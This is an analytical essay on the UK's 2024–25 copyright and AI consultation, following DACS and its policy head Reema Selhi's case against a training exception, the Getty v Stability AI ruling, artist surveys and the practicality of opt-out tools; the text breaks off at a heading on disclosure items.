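# Reema Selhi and DACS on the UK Copyright and AI Consultation of 2024–25

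## The consultation, DACS and Reema Selhi

Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025, the UK government consulted the public on how copyright law should apply to the training of AI models. Ministers favoured a new rule that would let developers copy protected works for training, even for commercial products, unless the copyright owner had objected in advance. The Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), a not-for-profit body that licenses visual artists' rights and pays them royalties, opposed the proposal. Reema Selhi, its head of policy and international, has made DACS's case in print and before Parliament.

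The dispute is largely about who has to act first. Ordinarily, a developer who wants to copy a picture asks the artist, who can refuse or name a price. In the Intellectual Property Office's consultation paper, *Copyright and AI* (2024), the government proposed letting developers copy without asking unless the artist had refused beforehand in a form that software can read. Much of DACS's case concerns whether artists would keep any real control or income under the proposed default.

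### DACS and its stake in the outcome

Artists founded DACS in 1984. It is a collective management organisation, which licenses rights for many owners and shares out the income. Selhi told a House of Lords inquiry on 2 December 2025 that DACS reaches 150,000 visual artists worldwide, including photographers, illustrators and fine artists (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Artists join for free, and DACS covers its costs by keeping a percentage of what it collects. It also has agreements with sister societies abroad to act for their members in the UK.

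DACS reported turnover of £19.9 million in its transparency report for 2024. Just over half, £10.4 million, came from the Artist's Resale Right, a royalty that artists and their heirs receive when an art market professional, such as an auction house or dealer, resells their work. DACS keeps 15% of this royalty. The income comes from sales of physical objects, so AI training does not affect it, which is why Selhi set it aside when she appeared before the Lords committee.

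Another £7.1 million came from collective licensing. Schools and companies photocopy and scan too many pages to negotiate over each picture, so the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which DACS owns jointly with three other bodies, sells each institution a single licence covering a range of publications. DACS receives part of the proceeds and keeps 14% of that. Artists claim their share once a year through a scheme called Payback.

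Direct licensing is the smallest of the three, at £2.4 million. A publisher or broadcaster asks to use a particular work, DACS negotiates a fee and keeps 25% of it, and the artist can refuse. Refusals by rights holders stopped 25 licences in 2024. On DACS's price list, a museum using pictures for what DACS calls digital engagement pays £10 a work for up to 100 works and £3 a work for between 5,001 and 10,000. Above that, the price is negotiated. Image generators may train on billions of pictures, so a licence for that would have to be much more like the photocopying kind. Selhi told the committee that DACS could offer blanket agreements for large models. She also saw room for bespoke, high-value licences, mainly for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of works, such as those of one artist.

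DACS has a financial interest in the argument because it would administer the licences it argues for. At its 2024 rates it would keep 14p of each pound AI companies paid for a collective licence and 25p for a direct one. Selhi was open about wanting the business. By December 2025 DACS had approached almost all the companies that make image generators about a copyright licence, and it had found no AI company willing to pay for DACS's own bank of about 200,000 images.

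This is a good reason to check DACS's claims about how practical licensing is and how much artists want it, but not to dismiss its case, since most of any fee would go to artists and DACS's members vote on how it distributes the money. DACS could also still have sold licences under the government's plan, because ministers expected artists who had objected to go on licensing their work, collectively if they wished. DACS stood to lose the fees for works whose owners had never objected, and those could well have been most works.

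Selhi speaks for DACS, not as an outside scholar. DACS used the same title for Selhi in its response to the government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, so the role predates the consultation by well over a year.

### Why training raises a copyright question

Copyright owners have the right to authorise or prohibit copying, and training an image generator involves a great deal of copying, mostly early on. Ed Newton-Rex, formerly of Stability AI and now head of the campaign group Fairly Trained, gave evidence alongside Selhi and described where the training images for Stable Diffusion, the company's 2022 image generator, came from. A separate organisation, LAION, started with Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It searched the pages for image tags, the code that tells a browser where a picture is stored, and downloaded the file from each address. The resulting dataset covered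 about 5 billion images.

During training, software analyses pictures together with descriptive words and learns which visual patterns go with which words. The finished model is a collection of numbers that nobody could browse for pictures, but someone had to copy the pictures before the software could analyse them. Lawyers call this kind of automated analysis of large amounts of material "text and data mining". According to the Intellectual Property Office, anyone whose data mining reproduces a copyright work needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies.

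A copyright exception permits people to use a work without the owner's permission, for example to quote a reasonable amount from someone else's book. The UK's exception for data mining is section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. It lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, so long as the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Chambers' *What now for creatives, rightsholders and AI businesses in the UK* rightly calls this exception narrow. A university group studying brushwork in thousands of paintings could rely on it, but a company building an image generator to sell could not.

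The government nevertheless described the law as disputed. Some developers argue that existing exceptions cover their training in the UK, or that UK law does not reach training they carry out abroad. In its statement *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (15 January 2025), the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a campaign group that includes DACS, denied that there was any uncertainty and said that UK law plainly forbids commercial data mining without a licence. The coalition is right about section 29A, but training abroad is a harder problem. Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, and by the government's own account the leading developers train their models in other countries. A British artist could therefore have no claim under UK law, even if the law is perfectly clear.

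### The plan of 2022

Ministers had tried to change the rule once before. In 2021 the Intellectual Property Office began a consultation on AI and intellectual property, asking among other things whether to widen the exceptions or leave AI companies to buy licences. DACS met artists and artists' estates online on 2 December 2021, wrote a report on what they said and based its consultation response on that report.

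In 2022 the government backed a new copyright exception that would allow data mining for any purpose, including commercial use. Copyright owners would have been unable to opt out, and the law firm Reed Smith calls the proposed exception unconditional. DACS said the exception would drastically weaken copyright protection and undermine licensing, which it called a vital source of revenue for artists at every stage of their careers. It also said it supported the development of AI and was willing to work on new kinds of licence for machine learning. DACS therefore already held its basic position, that AI training is acceptable if it is licensed, before ChatGPT was released.

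DACS's *AI & Artists* records that the government dropped the plan in February 2023. DACS has said that its evidence and briefings contributed to the decision. This may well be true, but it is DACS's own estimate of its influence and is hard to check.

### The four options of December 2024

A new government returned to the subject in December 2024 with three objectives. Rights holders should control the use of their work in AI and be able to charge for it. Developers should have easy and lawful access to large amounts of online material. There should also be more transparency about which works were used to train a model. The first two objectives conflict, and the options differ mainly in how they resolve this conflict.

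- **Option 0** was to leave the law alone. Ministers thought this would prolong the legal uncertainty for both sides.
- **Option 1** was to strengthen copyright, so that developers would need an express licence in every case. Companies offering services in the UK could not escape the requirement by training abroad. Ministers accepted that this would give rights holders more control, but feared that AI investment would go elsewhere and that some of the most capable models might not be available in Britain.
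- **Option 2** was a broad exception for data mining with few or no restrictions, close to what the previous government had proposed in 2022. Ministers now said that so radical a change was highly likely to constrain the growth of the creative industries.
- **Option 3** was an exception with an opt-out. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access unless the rights holder had reserved the rights in it, and measures on transparency would accompany the exception.

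Under option 3, which the government preferred, the exception would cover data mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. Developers would need lawful access to a work, but ministers counted anything available online as lawfully accessible, so this requirement would give little protection to an illustrator with a public portfolio. Owners would have to reserve their rights through an agreed mechanism, using a standardised, machine-readable format for online works. A developer who ignored a valid reservation would infringe copyright. Developers would also have to be more open about the sources of their training material.

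Ministers promised not to introduce the exception without the measures on transparency and on reserving rights, which they called fundamental to its effectiveness. They also suggested that the package should take effect only once workable technology existed. A critic of option 3 who points out that today's opt-out tools are poor is therefore partly repeating what the government had already conceded. Ministers modelled the scheme on Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, but acknowledged that the European opt-out had been applied inconsistently and that it was unclear how far it had led to more licensing.

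The consultation's first question was whether respondents agreed that option 3 was the most likely to meet the government's objectives, and the second was "Which option do you prefer and why?" Of the roughly 10,000 responses submitted through the government's online portal, 3% favoured option 3, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). The existing law remains in force.

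### What DACS has put on record

DACS published its response to the earlier consultation, but its response to this one does not appear to be public. The government promised to publish a summary of the responses and warned that it might release individual ones under freedom of information law, so the text may still become public. For now, DACS's position can only be drawn from other statements made before, during and after the ten-week consultation.

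The fullest early source is Selhi's (2024) article *AI and Artists*, in the *Journal of IP in Practice*. Selhi reported on a survey from the end of 2023, to which 1,000 artists and artists' representatives responded, and made five recommendations to the government. Selhi stated flatly that UK copyright law needs no further exceptions, because developers can and should license whatever they need for training. This was not a response to option 3, which the government had yet to propose. DACS had already asked for an opt-in, with full consent before training, in its response to the 2023 white paper.

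There is much less from the consultation period itself. Making Mark's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence ends 25 February* (2025), an art blog post, quoted DACS as saying that the government's approach put UK creativity at risk. DACS called the prospect of AI copying artists' entire output and then competing with them "deeply dystopian". The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, to which DACS belongs, had already said in *AI And Copyright Consultation* that rights holders did not support the proposed exception. CISAC, an international body for collecting societies, made a submission supporting DACS and three other British members, and strongly advised against extending the data mining exception to commercial uses.

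Two later statements are more specific. *Artists should receive retrospective payments for works used to train AI* (Ware, 2025) reports that on 20 October 2025 DACS and three other visual arts organisations called for an end to unauthorised scraping, disclosure of training datasets, fair licences and payment for past use. Selhi's evidence to the Lords in December gives the most detailed account of DACS's views, including a disclosure framework that DACS had drawn up with AI experts. By then Selhi had had about nine months to see how the proposal fared, so her evidence may not match what DACS wrote in February.

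DACS opposed options 2 and 3, but which option it preferred is less certain. Making a Mark described option 1 as the general consensus among arts bodies, and Artists' Union England recommended it to its members, but neither establishes how DACS answered. In its January statement, the coalition asked ministers to keep open the possibility of enforcing existing law and adding transparency rules, which does not exactly match any of the four options. Selhi similarly told the Communications and Digital Committee that "we do not necessarily have to open up copyright", because the government could put transparency measures into other regulation. This is closer to option 0 with a duty of disclosure added than to the stronger copyright law of option 1.

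## Why DACS rejects a copyright exception for AI training

DACS objects to the copyright exception in option 3, even with an opt-out. Before ministers proposed a scheme that relied on opt-out tools, Selhi wrote in her 2024 article that developers should respect an artist's opt-out, but that these tools do not replace licensing the works used for training.

Selhi's wider argument is roughly that UK law already requires developers to get permission, and most artists would give it for a fee. But developers won't pay if an exception lets them use the work for free, or if they expect one soon. This claim about developers matters most, because artists could have sold licences under option 3 too. If developers had kept paying, option 3 might have been a reasonable policy even if DACS is right about the law and what artists want.

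### What UK law requires

Selhi told the Communications and Digital Committee that copyright has been clear that using someone's work without permission infringes their rights. This is close to right for commercial AI training in the UK, but too broad as a general statement, since every copyright exception permits some use without permission.

Developers who disagree rely on two exceptions. Section 29A is limited to non-commercial research. Section 28A covers temporary copies, such as those a web browser keeps in its cache. A copy qualifies only if it is transient or incidental, is an essential part of a technological process and has no independent economic significance. It must also be made solely to enable a network transmission or a lawful use of the work. A developer who downloads millions of pictures and keeps them for training would struggle to meet those conditions.

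Ministers have since come close to conceding the point. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), anyone who downloads works in the UK for training infringes copyright unless they have a licence or are covered by an exception, which happens only in specific and limited cases. The government also concluded that the existing exceptions are not a significant obstacle to licensing. Fifteen months earlier, it had treated legal uncertainty as a main reason to change the law.

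BILETA, an association of academics who work on law and technology, took a different view in its consultation response and preferred option 2, the broad exception. It argued that there is so far no evidence that training generative AI infringes copyright, because the consensus in the literature is that training does not permanently reproduce the training data. But this argument is about the finished model, and a developer has already copied the pictures by the time training starts. It is therefore little help to a company that trains in the UK, though much more relevant to one that trains abroad and then offers the model to British customers.

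### Getty Images v Stability AI

That second situation came before the High Court when the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) on 4 November 2025. It was the first UK ruling on copyright and AI training, but it left DACS's main legal claim untested.

Getty originally claimed that copying its pictures to train the model infringed copyright. It withdrew this claim during the trial because the training had taken place outside the UK, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. The judge later required the court's order to make clear that she had not ruled on the claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Newton-Rex told the Lords committee that Stability would almost certainly have lost if it had trained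 the model in the UK. He may well be right, but no UK court has decided the question.

Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that an AI model could be an "article", wherever the developer had trained it, but held that it could be an infringing copy only if it contained or reproduced a copy of the work. Getty had not claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, so the claim failed.

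The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and a key question is whether a model has to store a copy. Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a developer could no longer avoid UK copyright law by training a model in the United States and selling it in the UK, and DACS would have much more bargaining power. If Getty loses, an artist would have to show that the model contains a copy. A Munich court accepted such an argument for song lyrics that an OpenAI model had output, but this would be hard to show for one photograph among billions. The appeal will not settle whether training in the UK infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that claim.

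The location of training also affects DACS's demand for back payment, made two weeks before the judgment. Artists have a legal claim if a company copied their works in the UK without a licence or an exception, but under the High Court's reading of the law they have little to sue over in Britain if the copying happened abroad. They would then need a foreign court, a voluntary settlement or new legislation.

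### Whether artists want to license

DACS's evidence on this is its survey of late 2023. The main results, from DACS's *89% of UK artists want the Government to better protect their work*, were:

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers should ask before training on their work | 95% |
| Artists should receive payment for it | 94% |
| Artists should receive credit | 93% |
| Would sign up for a licensing mechanism that pays them | 84% |
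| Concerned about the use of their work in training | 74% |

The first and fourth results matter most here. Most respondents were willing to let AI companies use their work but wanted to be asked first, which option 3 would not have required.

DACS announced the survey on its website on 8 September 2023, with a closing date of 2 October. It sent the online questionnaire to all its artist members, who number 180,000 worldwide according to Clarke's *Visual artists need better protection from AI, group warns* (2024). It also advertised the survey on social media, according to DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in* (2024). Of the 1,000 people who answered, 94.2% were artists and the rest were artists' representatives or beneficiaries.

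The survey's respondents were self-selected. At most about one DACS member in 180 replied, and people who felt strongly about AI were probably more likely to do so. DACS's members also chose to join an organisation that collects royalties for them, so they may like licensing more than other artists do. The survey therefore does not establish that 84% of British artists would license their work. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025) cites the 84% alongside a similar figure, 81%, from a poll of members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. That poll offers some support, but its respondents also belonged to a royalty-collecting body.

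The published question does not mention a price either. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group for creators' organisations, told the government that any payments to individuals would be very small. Someone who would sign up for £50 a year might not do so for 50p. I think the survey shows that many DACS members are open to a paid scheme, but not much more than that.

There is also some tension between what artists told DACS and what DACS asked for. After the survey, it recommended that the government adopt blanket licensing and levy schemes, as other countries have done. A levy can pay artists without anyone asking them first. In much of Europe, levies on copying equipment compensate authors for private copying that an exception already allows. In December 2025 Indian officials proposed a similar scheme for AI, a mandatory licence under which developers would pay and collecting societies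 would pass the money on. The UK government describes this as, in effect, a broad exception, since owners could not refuse. Such a scheme would satisfy the 94% who wanted payment but not the 95% who wanted to be asked. By December 2025 Selhi was telling peers that the government need not play any greater role in the licensing market, whereas in 2024 she had called for legislation to secure payment.

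### Whether developers would pay

AI companies pay for access to pictures, but the artists who made them do not necessarily benefit. Selhi asked the Communications and Digital Committee to distinguish content deals, which give a company access to files, from copyright licences, which let the copyright owner charge for permission to copy the works. Her example of a content deal was Getty's partnership with the AI search company Perplexity, which she said was for access to high-quality images and their metadata (the descriptive information attached to them). She said many rights holders earn nothing from such agreements because AI companies do not think they need a copyright licence.

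The distinction is useful, though a single contract can cover both. Getty told the government that its licence agreements define how customers may use pictures in AI, and that "all licensed content is allocated a share of licensing fees". Getty was describing its licences in general, so this does not establish what photographers received from the Perplexity deal. But it does suggest that photographers can receive a share of the fees when an image library makes a deal.

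Selhi's most direct evidence came from DACS's own attempts to sell licences. She said that many of the image-generator companies DACS approached about a copyright licence replied that they would wait to see where the government's consultation went. She did not name the companies or say how many there were, and their replies may have been polite refusals. Her account is plausible, but it is anecdotal and comes from the organisation that was trying to sell the licences.

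Selhi said no AI company would pay for DACS's image bank because they could probably get the pictures elsewhere for free. That cannot be the whole explanation, since by her own account the bank includes images from the Andy Warhol Foundation that are available nowhere else. The bank's small size may be another reason. The dataset behind Stable Diffusion had about 25,000 times as many pictures, so a company building a general image generator would gain little from buying the bank. It might be worth more to a company fine-tuning a model on particular artists.

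Selhi wanted British ministers to promise before Christmas that they would not introduce a data mining exception, as Australia had done in October 2025. She said that "anecdotally" Australia's announcement had really encouraged licensing there, but she was speaking at most two months later and gave no figures. Serena Dederding of the CLA also called the decision a positive step for licensing, again without figures. Australia is a good precedent for ruling out an exception, but this testimony is weak evidence that doing so raises artists' income.

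Other witnesses and respondents, all of them campaigning against the exception, also thought that the mere prospect of it was putting buyers off. The Society of Authors told the government that the consultation itself was creating uncertainty and harming the market. Newton-Rex was very confident that a number of British AI companies had held off licensing because of ministers' messages, and said he knew of investors who had refused to back companies that paid for training data.

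However, some sellers found buyers while the exception was still under consideration. The Independent Publishers' Guild said in its consultation response that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were actively discussing it. Newton-Rex counted at least 30 very large deals before 2025. The threat of a UK exception therefore cannot fully explain why DACS found no customers. American law may matter more. Developers in the US argue that training is "fair use", a defence that allows some copying without permission, and US courts have received more than 70 copyright cases about AI. A company waiting for those rulings would have a reason not to pay for licences, regardless of what the UK did.

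### The case for option 3

Supporters of option 3 answered the claim that developers would stop paying by arguing that an artist who opts out can still charge. DECaDE, a publicly funded research centre on the digital economy, supported a compromise of this kind in its *Response to the UK Government Open Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It thought option 3 best balanced innovation against rights holders' concerns, and argued that emerging technical standards and decentralised technologies could uphold creators' rights. The British Copyright Council sided with DACS in its *BCC Copyright and AI Submission*, arguing that the exception would in effect give free access to UK works and would not promote licensing.

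Who is right depends on how many owners would opt out. The UK Government considered two scenarios in its 2026 report. If owners opted out a large share of works, developers would still need licences to assemble a big enough dataset, and little would change. Several AI companies opposed option 3 because they expected this. If few owners opted out, the result would be close to option 2, and anyone selling a licence would be competing with free copies. Officials could not say which was more likely. They thought a difficult opt-out would leave more works by individuals and small businesses open to use, so the outcome depends largely on whether artists could opt out in practice.

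The technology trade bodies were more concerned about where companies would train. The Startup Coalition, which represents UK startups, said AI companies would train on British data whether or not its owners opted out, and "the only difference will be the UK will not see the economic upside". Some members of techUK, the industry's main trade body, called option 3 the "minimum bar necessary" for the UK to stay competitive.

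If the biggest developers train in the United States, ruling out a British exception will not make them pay British artists, which is a serious problem for DACS. But their ability to train abroad is also a weak argument for option 3. A company that can already train abroad has little reason to move to Britain for an exception that copyright owners can opt out of, and the government accepted that the exception might not decide where many firms train. Energy costs and access to computing power also affect that choice.

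UK law has more effect on smaller companies that fine-tune an existing model. The government thinks British firms that do this with specialist datasets are less able to move the work abroad. Selhi also sees the best opportunities for high-value licences in fine-tuning, so DACS's case against an exception is strongest there. But many of the customers would be startups, and techUK says its smaller members already find it hard to get data at scale.

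### What the government did

Respondents to the consultation overwhelmingly opposed option 3. According to Ocula's *UK artists demand tighter protections from AI*, 88% of those who used the online form chose option 1, which would require developers to have a licence in every case, and 0.5% wanted a broad exception. When officials later added the preferences of people who had replied by email, option 1 fell to 81%, option 0 had 10%, and option 3 stayed at 3%. Many who chose option 1 were happy with existing copyright law and mainly wanted transparency and better enforcement, much as Selhi did.

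These figures show that the creative industries were organised and almost united, and that option 3 had few enthusiastic defenders even among AI companies. They don't measure public opinion, because most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries. Many responses repeated or adapted template answers that campaigners had circulated, and officials counted each one separately.

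Ministers had begun to back away from the exception before Selhi gave evidence in December 2025. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, told the witnesses that the technology and culture secretaries, Liz Kendall and Lisa Nandy, were talking of a "reset" and said they no longer had a preferred option. Selhi said the rest of the industry had not necessarily registered the change, and that artists needed a clear statement that the exception would not happen.

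The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee largely agreed with her in *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, published on 6 March 2026. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse* reported that peers warned weakening copyright would be a "poor bet", doubted that a commercial data mining exception would expand the AI sector much, and expected it to stall the licensing market. They told the government to abandon its proposals and develop licensing instead. The British Copyright Council's policy director agreed with the committee in *BCC welcomes recommendations of Lords Digital and Communications Committee report* that ministers must "decisively rule out any copyright exception".

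The UK Government published its own report twelve days later. It confirmed that a broad exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward" and promised to consider the committee's findings carefully. It did not rule out an exception, and its wording leaves room for a narrower one, such as one for research. Ministers said they would gather more evidence, watch the courts and other countries, and consider alternative policies. They said they would not change copyright law until they were confident that reform would meet their objectives.

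Selhi had asked for more than this. If she is right that companies put off paying while an exception remains possible, dropping the preference gives them only a weak reason to start. A company that told DACS in 2025 it would wait for the consultation's outcome could reasonably still be waiting.

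## Whether visual artists could use an opt-out

Under option 3, artists would have kept control of their work only if they could easily object to training and the objection applied to every copy. The several ways to object cover different things.

### How the main methods work

The most widely used opt-out tool is robots.txt, a small text file at the root of a website. It lists crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages automatically, and the parts of the site each one may visit. An illustrator can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay out of a portfolio site with two lines, one naming the crawler and one disallowing the whole site. But crawlers can ignore the file. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested which AI crawlers obeyed it on websites they controlled. Most of the crawlers that large AI companies use to gather training data obeyed it, but ByteDance's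 did not.

A robots.txt file on the illustrator's site covers all the work there, including anything added later, but not work shown on other sites. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds that a redirect between pages can lose the opt-out preference, and that rights holders cannot always influence the file on a site that shows their work.

Artists can also put the objection in the image file's metadata, which stays with the file when someone copies it to another website, unless software removes it. The Association of Photographers told the government that such data "is not robust, cannot be locked" and often disappears when someone uploads a picture to a platform.

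A central registry would list works whose owners object, and developers would check their datasets against it. The opt-out would then apply to a work wherever a copy appears. The UK Government noted in its 2026 report that a registry can also block training on works already in a dataset, whatever metadata came with them. But somebody has to build and run the registry, developers have to use it, and their software has to recognise each work. The European Commission has commissioned a feasibility study of such a registry.

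Respondents to the consultation also disagreed about how far an opt-out should legally reach. Many rights holders wanted an opt-out attached to one copy of a work to protect all other copies. AI developers preferred signals that a crawler can read where it collects the data. OpenAI warned that opt-outs arriving later would require a new legal review for every training run.

### One illustration, three copies

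Suppose an illustrator posts a picture on a personal website. A publisher puts it on a book cover, which an online bookshop displays. A gallery visitor photographs the original and posts the photograph. Selhi mentioned book covers and gallery photographs to the Communications and Digital Committee, though she was arguing that they make images harder to license.

| Copy | robots.txt on the artist's site | Metadata in the artist's file | Central registry |
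|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on the artist's site | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Book cover on the bookshop's site | Not covered | Covered only if the publisher and bookshop keep the metadata | Covered if software recognises the picture within the cover |
| Visitor's photograph | Not covered | Not covered, because the camera creates a new file | Covered if software recognises the picture within the photograph |

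Calling a copy "covered" assumes that developers check the opt-out signal and obey it. The illustrator could ask the publisher to preserve the metadata, but has no contract with the visitor who photographed the work. Of the three methods, only a registry could work for that photograph, and it would have to match the original to a picture taken at an angle, perhaps with someone's head blocking part of it.

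LAION's dataset shows why the extra copies matter. LAION took image addresses from the web pages in Common Crawl's archive, so it would have treated these three copies as unrelated pictures. Even if the illustrator had blocked Common Crawl's crawler, the picture could have entered the dataset through the bookshop. The address of the copy on the illustrator's own site could also have entered the archive through a blog that displayed the picture by pointing to that file. To respect the illustrator's opt-out, whoever downloaded the file later would have had to check the settings on the illustrator's site as well.

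The law might not help artists with the unmarked copies. In *Kneschke v LAION*, the Hamburg courts found that the EU's opt-out exception covers copying pictures to assemble a dataset if the pictures are lawfully accessible and their owners have not reserved their rights. A British exception on the same model could have let a dataset builder keep the bookshop's copy, unless an opt-out made elsewhere also applied to that copy.

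Newton-Rex, who composes choral music, described the same problem to the committee. Choirs buy the sheet music, perform it and sometimes broadcast a recording without contacting the composer, who has no chance to opt the recording out. This is the most serious objection to the opt-out, because artists can't fix the problem however diligent they are.

### A thousand images a day

Selhi's own example is less convincing. She told the committee that ministers did not understand creators' working lives, because someone who produces 1,000 or 2,000 images a day would need to opt out each one. Assuming one minute per image, opting out a day's work would take about 17 to 33 hours, so the artist would fall further behind every day.

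Hardly anyone would need to opt out one work at a time, because a robots.txt file covers a whole site and photo software can write the same metadata into a folder of images. Selhi's numbers also fit a photographer at a wedding or a football match much better than a painter, and most of those photographs will never go online, where a crawler could find them. The arithmetic would matter if artists had to register each work separately. Some AI firms do require owners to notify them about individual works, but the government had not proposed this as the general rule.

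The remaining burden grows with the number of places where the work appears. An illustrator with 40 clients may have pictures on 40 websites, each with its own owner and settings. Making a Mark quoted a survey by the Association of Illustrators in which 92.65% of illustrators said opting out would be practically impossible without damaging their business. The association cited the time involved and the copies on clients' websites. The survey measured opinion, and the association was campaigning against the proposal, but its point about clients' websites is sound.

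Alina Trapova of University College London asked whether a collective management organisation could reserve rights for its members. If so, DACS could perhaps opt out for all its artists at once, which would address much of Selhi's complaint about time. Developers would still need to know which of the pictures they had collected were by DACS members.

Artists' incomes also affect how much administration they can afford. Selhi told peers that the creators she represents earn around £12,500 a year on average, though her point was that artists have many problems besides AI. DACS had used the same figure in 2023, calling it median pay, which means half of artists earned less, and attributing it to "a recent survey". In a 2024 article, Selhi traces the figure to *Livelihoods of Visual Artists: 2016 Data Report*, which the research company TBR produced with funding from Arts Council England. The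 report was published in December 2018, so it was at least four years old when DACS called the survey recent.

Selhi gave the committee no source for her figure in December 2025. By then she may have been relying on a newer study of visual artists' earnings by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, so the figure was not necessarily nine years old. It suggests that a typical artist is unlikely to be able to pay someone else to handle an opt-out, but it doesn't show how hard an opt-out is to use.

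### How many people opt out

Newton-Rex told the committee that he had run an opt-out scheme at an AI company and that fewer than 10% of those eligible opted out. He said some had missed the email and others were unsure of the implications. He concluded that companies run opt-out schemes when they do not want people to opt out.

Newton-Rex did not name the scheme, but it was probably the one for Stable Audio. He led the development of this music generator at Stability AI, according to *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*. The company launched it in September 2023 and trained it on licensed music from a library called AudioSparx, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches text-to-music generator trained on licensed content*. Newton-Rex also told peers about a deal at Stability that covered 800,000 songs in return for a share of revenue. Option 3 offered nothing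 to artists who stayed in, but if the deal and the scheme were the same, some musicians may have stayed in because they hoped to be paid.

On the other hand, Stability had a list of people to email about its scheme. Nobody would have emailed every illustrator in Britain about option 3, so even fewer might have opted out. The figure is good evidence that silence is not consent, but it comes from one scheme, probably for musicians, and does not show how many British artists would have used option 3.

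Liu and colleagues provide better evidence about visual artists. They surveyed 203 artists, more than half of them in North America, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, 75% of that group said they were likely or very likely to use it. Of the 38 artists who had their own websites and already knew about the file, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. The researchers recruited through artists' social and professional networks, which may have favoured people who were already worried about AI. If so, awareness among artists generally could be even lower.

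Many artists could not have edited robots.txt anyway. The same researchers checked 1,182 artists' websites, taken from the directories of two American associations, and found that eight services hosted over 78% of them. Of those eight, only Squarespace and the paid version of Wix let customers block AI crawlers through robots.txt. Squarespace had a switch for it, and paying Wix customers could edit the file. Together the two hosted about 30% of the sites. About 17% of the artists on Squarespace had turned the switch on, and none of those on Wix had blocked an AI crawler. Google's statement to the UK government that site owners overwhelmingly understand robots.txt and can use it does not describe these artists, though it may be true of the site owners who give Google feedback.

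Hosting services have added more controls since 2024, and newer figures come from countries that already have the kind of law ministers proposed. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% to 3.82% across the five countries. These figures are probably underestimates, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl and left out many that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak sites, which avoided this problem, 4.30% opted out.

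Most of these sites do not belong to artists, and some owners may want AI systems to find them, so a low opt-out rate does not prove that people tried to opt out and failed. But Lawenda also found that the rate depended heavily on the platform's default setting. On platforms that opted customers out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to turn it on themselves.

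The reply to Selhi that a site-wide setting takes only a moment is correct but incomplete, because very few people change the setting. Ministers could have partly solved this by requiring hosting services to opt artists out by default. EU law is unclear on whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own decision, and the UK would have had to settle that point. Even with that default, the artist would have had no control over the bookshop's copy.

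### Opt-in and technical standards

Opt-out tools can still be useful, and DACS does not reject them. In 2024 Selhi wanted developers to honour them, but not as a substitute for licences. When it called for an opt-in system in 2023, DACS argued that opt-outs would not be sufficient where a model cannot "unlearn" what it has already learned. For example, adding a robots.txt file to a website today does not affect models that have already been trained on its images.

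The two statements are compatible. DACS wants the law to require permission, with opt-out tools as an additional protection. It objects to a law that takes away artists' right to refuse if they have not used the tools.

Some developers of these tools agree. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, responded to the consultation jointly with PLUS, which develops standards for image licensing. They argued that their photo metadata, combined with other tools, could make opt-in technically feasible and scalable. They accepted that the same metadata could support an opt-out, but said an opt-out does not currently protect owners well.

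A picture that has lost its metadata looks available under an opt-out but unavailable under an opt-in. In the first case the artist is harmed by the mistake, while in the second the developer has to leave the picture out or find its owner. An opt-in would therefore protect the bookshop's copy and the visitor's photograph even if neither carried any information. However, someone who did not own a picture could still mark it as available, and developers would have far fewer pictures to use without further enquiry.

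DECaDE told the government that writing technical requirements into law would improve legal certainty but might reduce flexibility and innovation. Its case for option 3 relied heavily on standards that were not yet in general use.

A year later the UK Government found that the tools were improving quickly but still did not meet all rights holders' needs. Individuals and small businesses often lack the time, money and knowledge to use them, and platforms do not apply them consistently. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, was working on a version of robots.txt that would let a site refuse AI training while still appearing in ordinary search results. This would help illustrators who need clients to find them. But the task force's working group had not agreed how to treat AI systems that look up web pages to answer a question.

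Ministers decided against legislating on the tools for now. They proposed to develop best practice with industry and keep the need for regulation under review. The EU has gone further. Developers that sign its code of practice for AI commit to following robots.txt and complying with reservations in metadata. UK officials expect British artists to benefit somewhat, because developers are likely to use the same technical measures in different countries.

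## What DACS wants AI developers to disclose

Artists can't tell whether a developer obeyed an opt-out or should have bought a licence unless they know which pictures it copied. UK law does not require developers to publish this information. In its response to the 2023 white paper, DACS asked for AI companies to be open about what data they use and where they get it. Two years later it set out in detail what they should disclose.

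### The ten items

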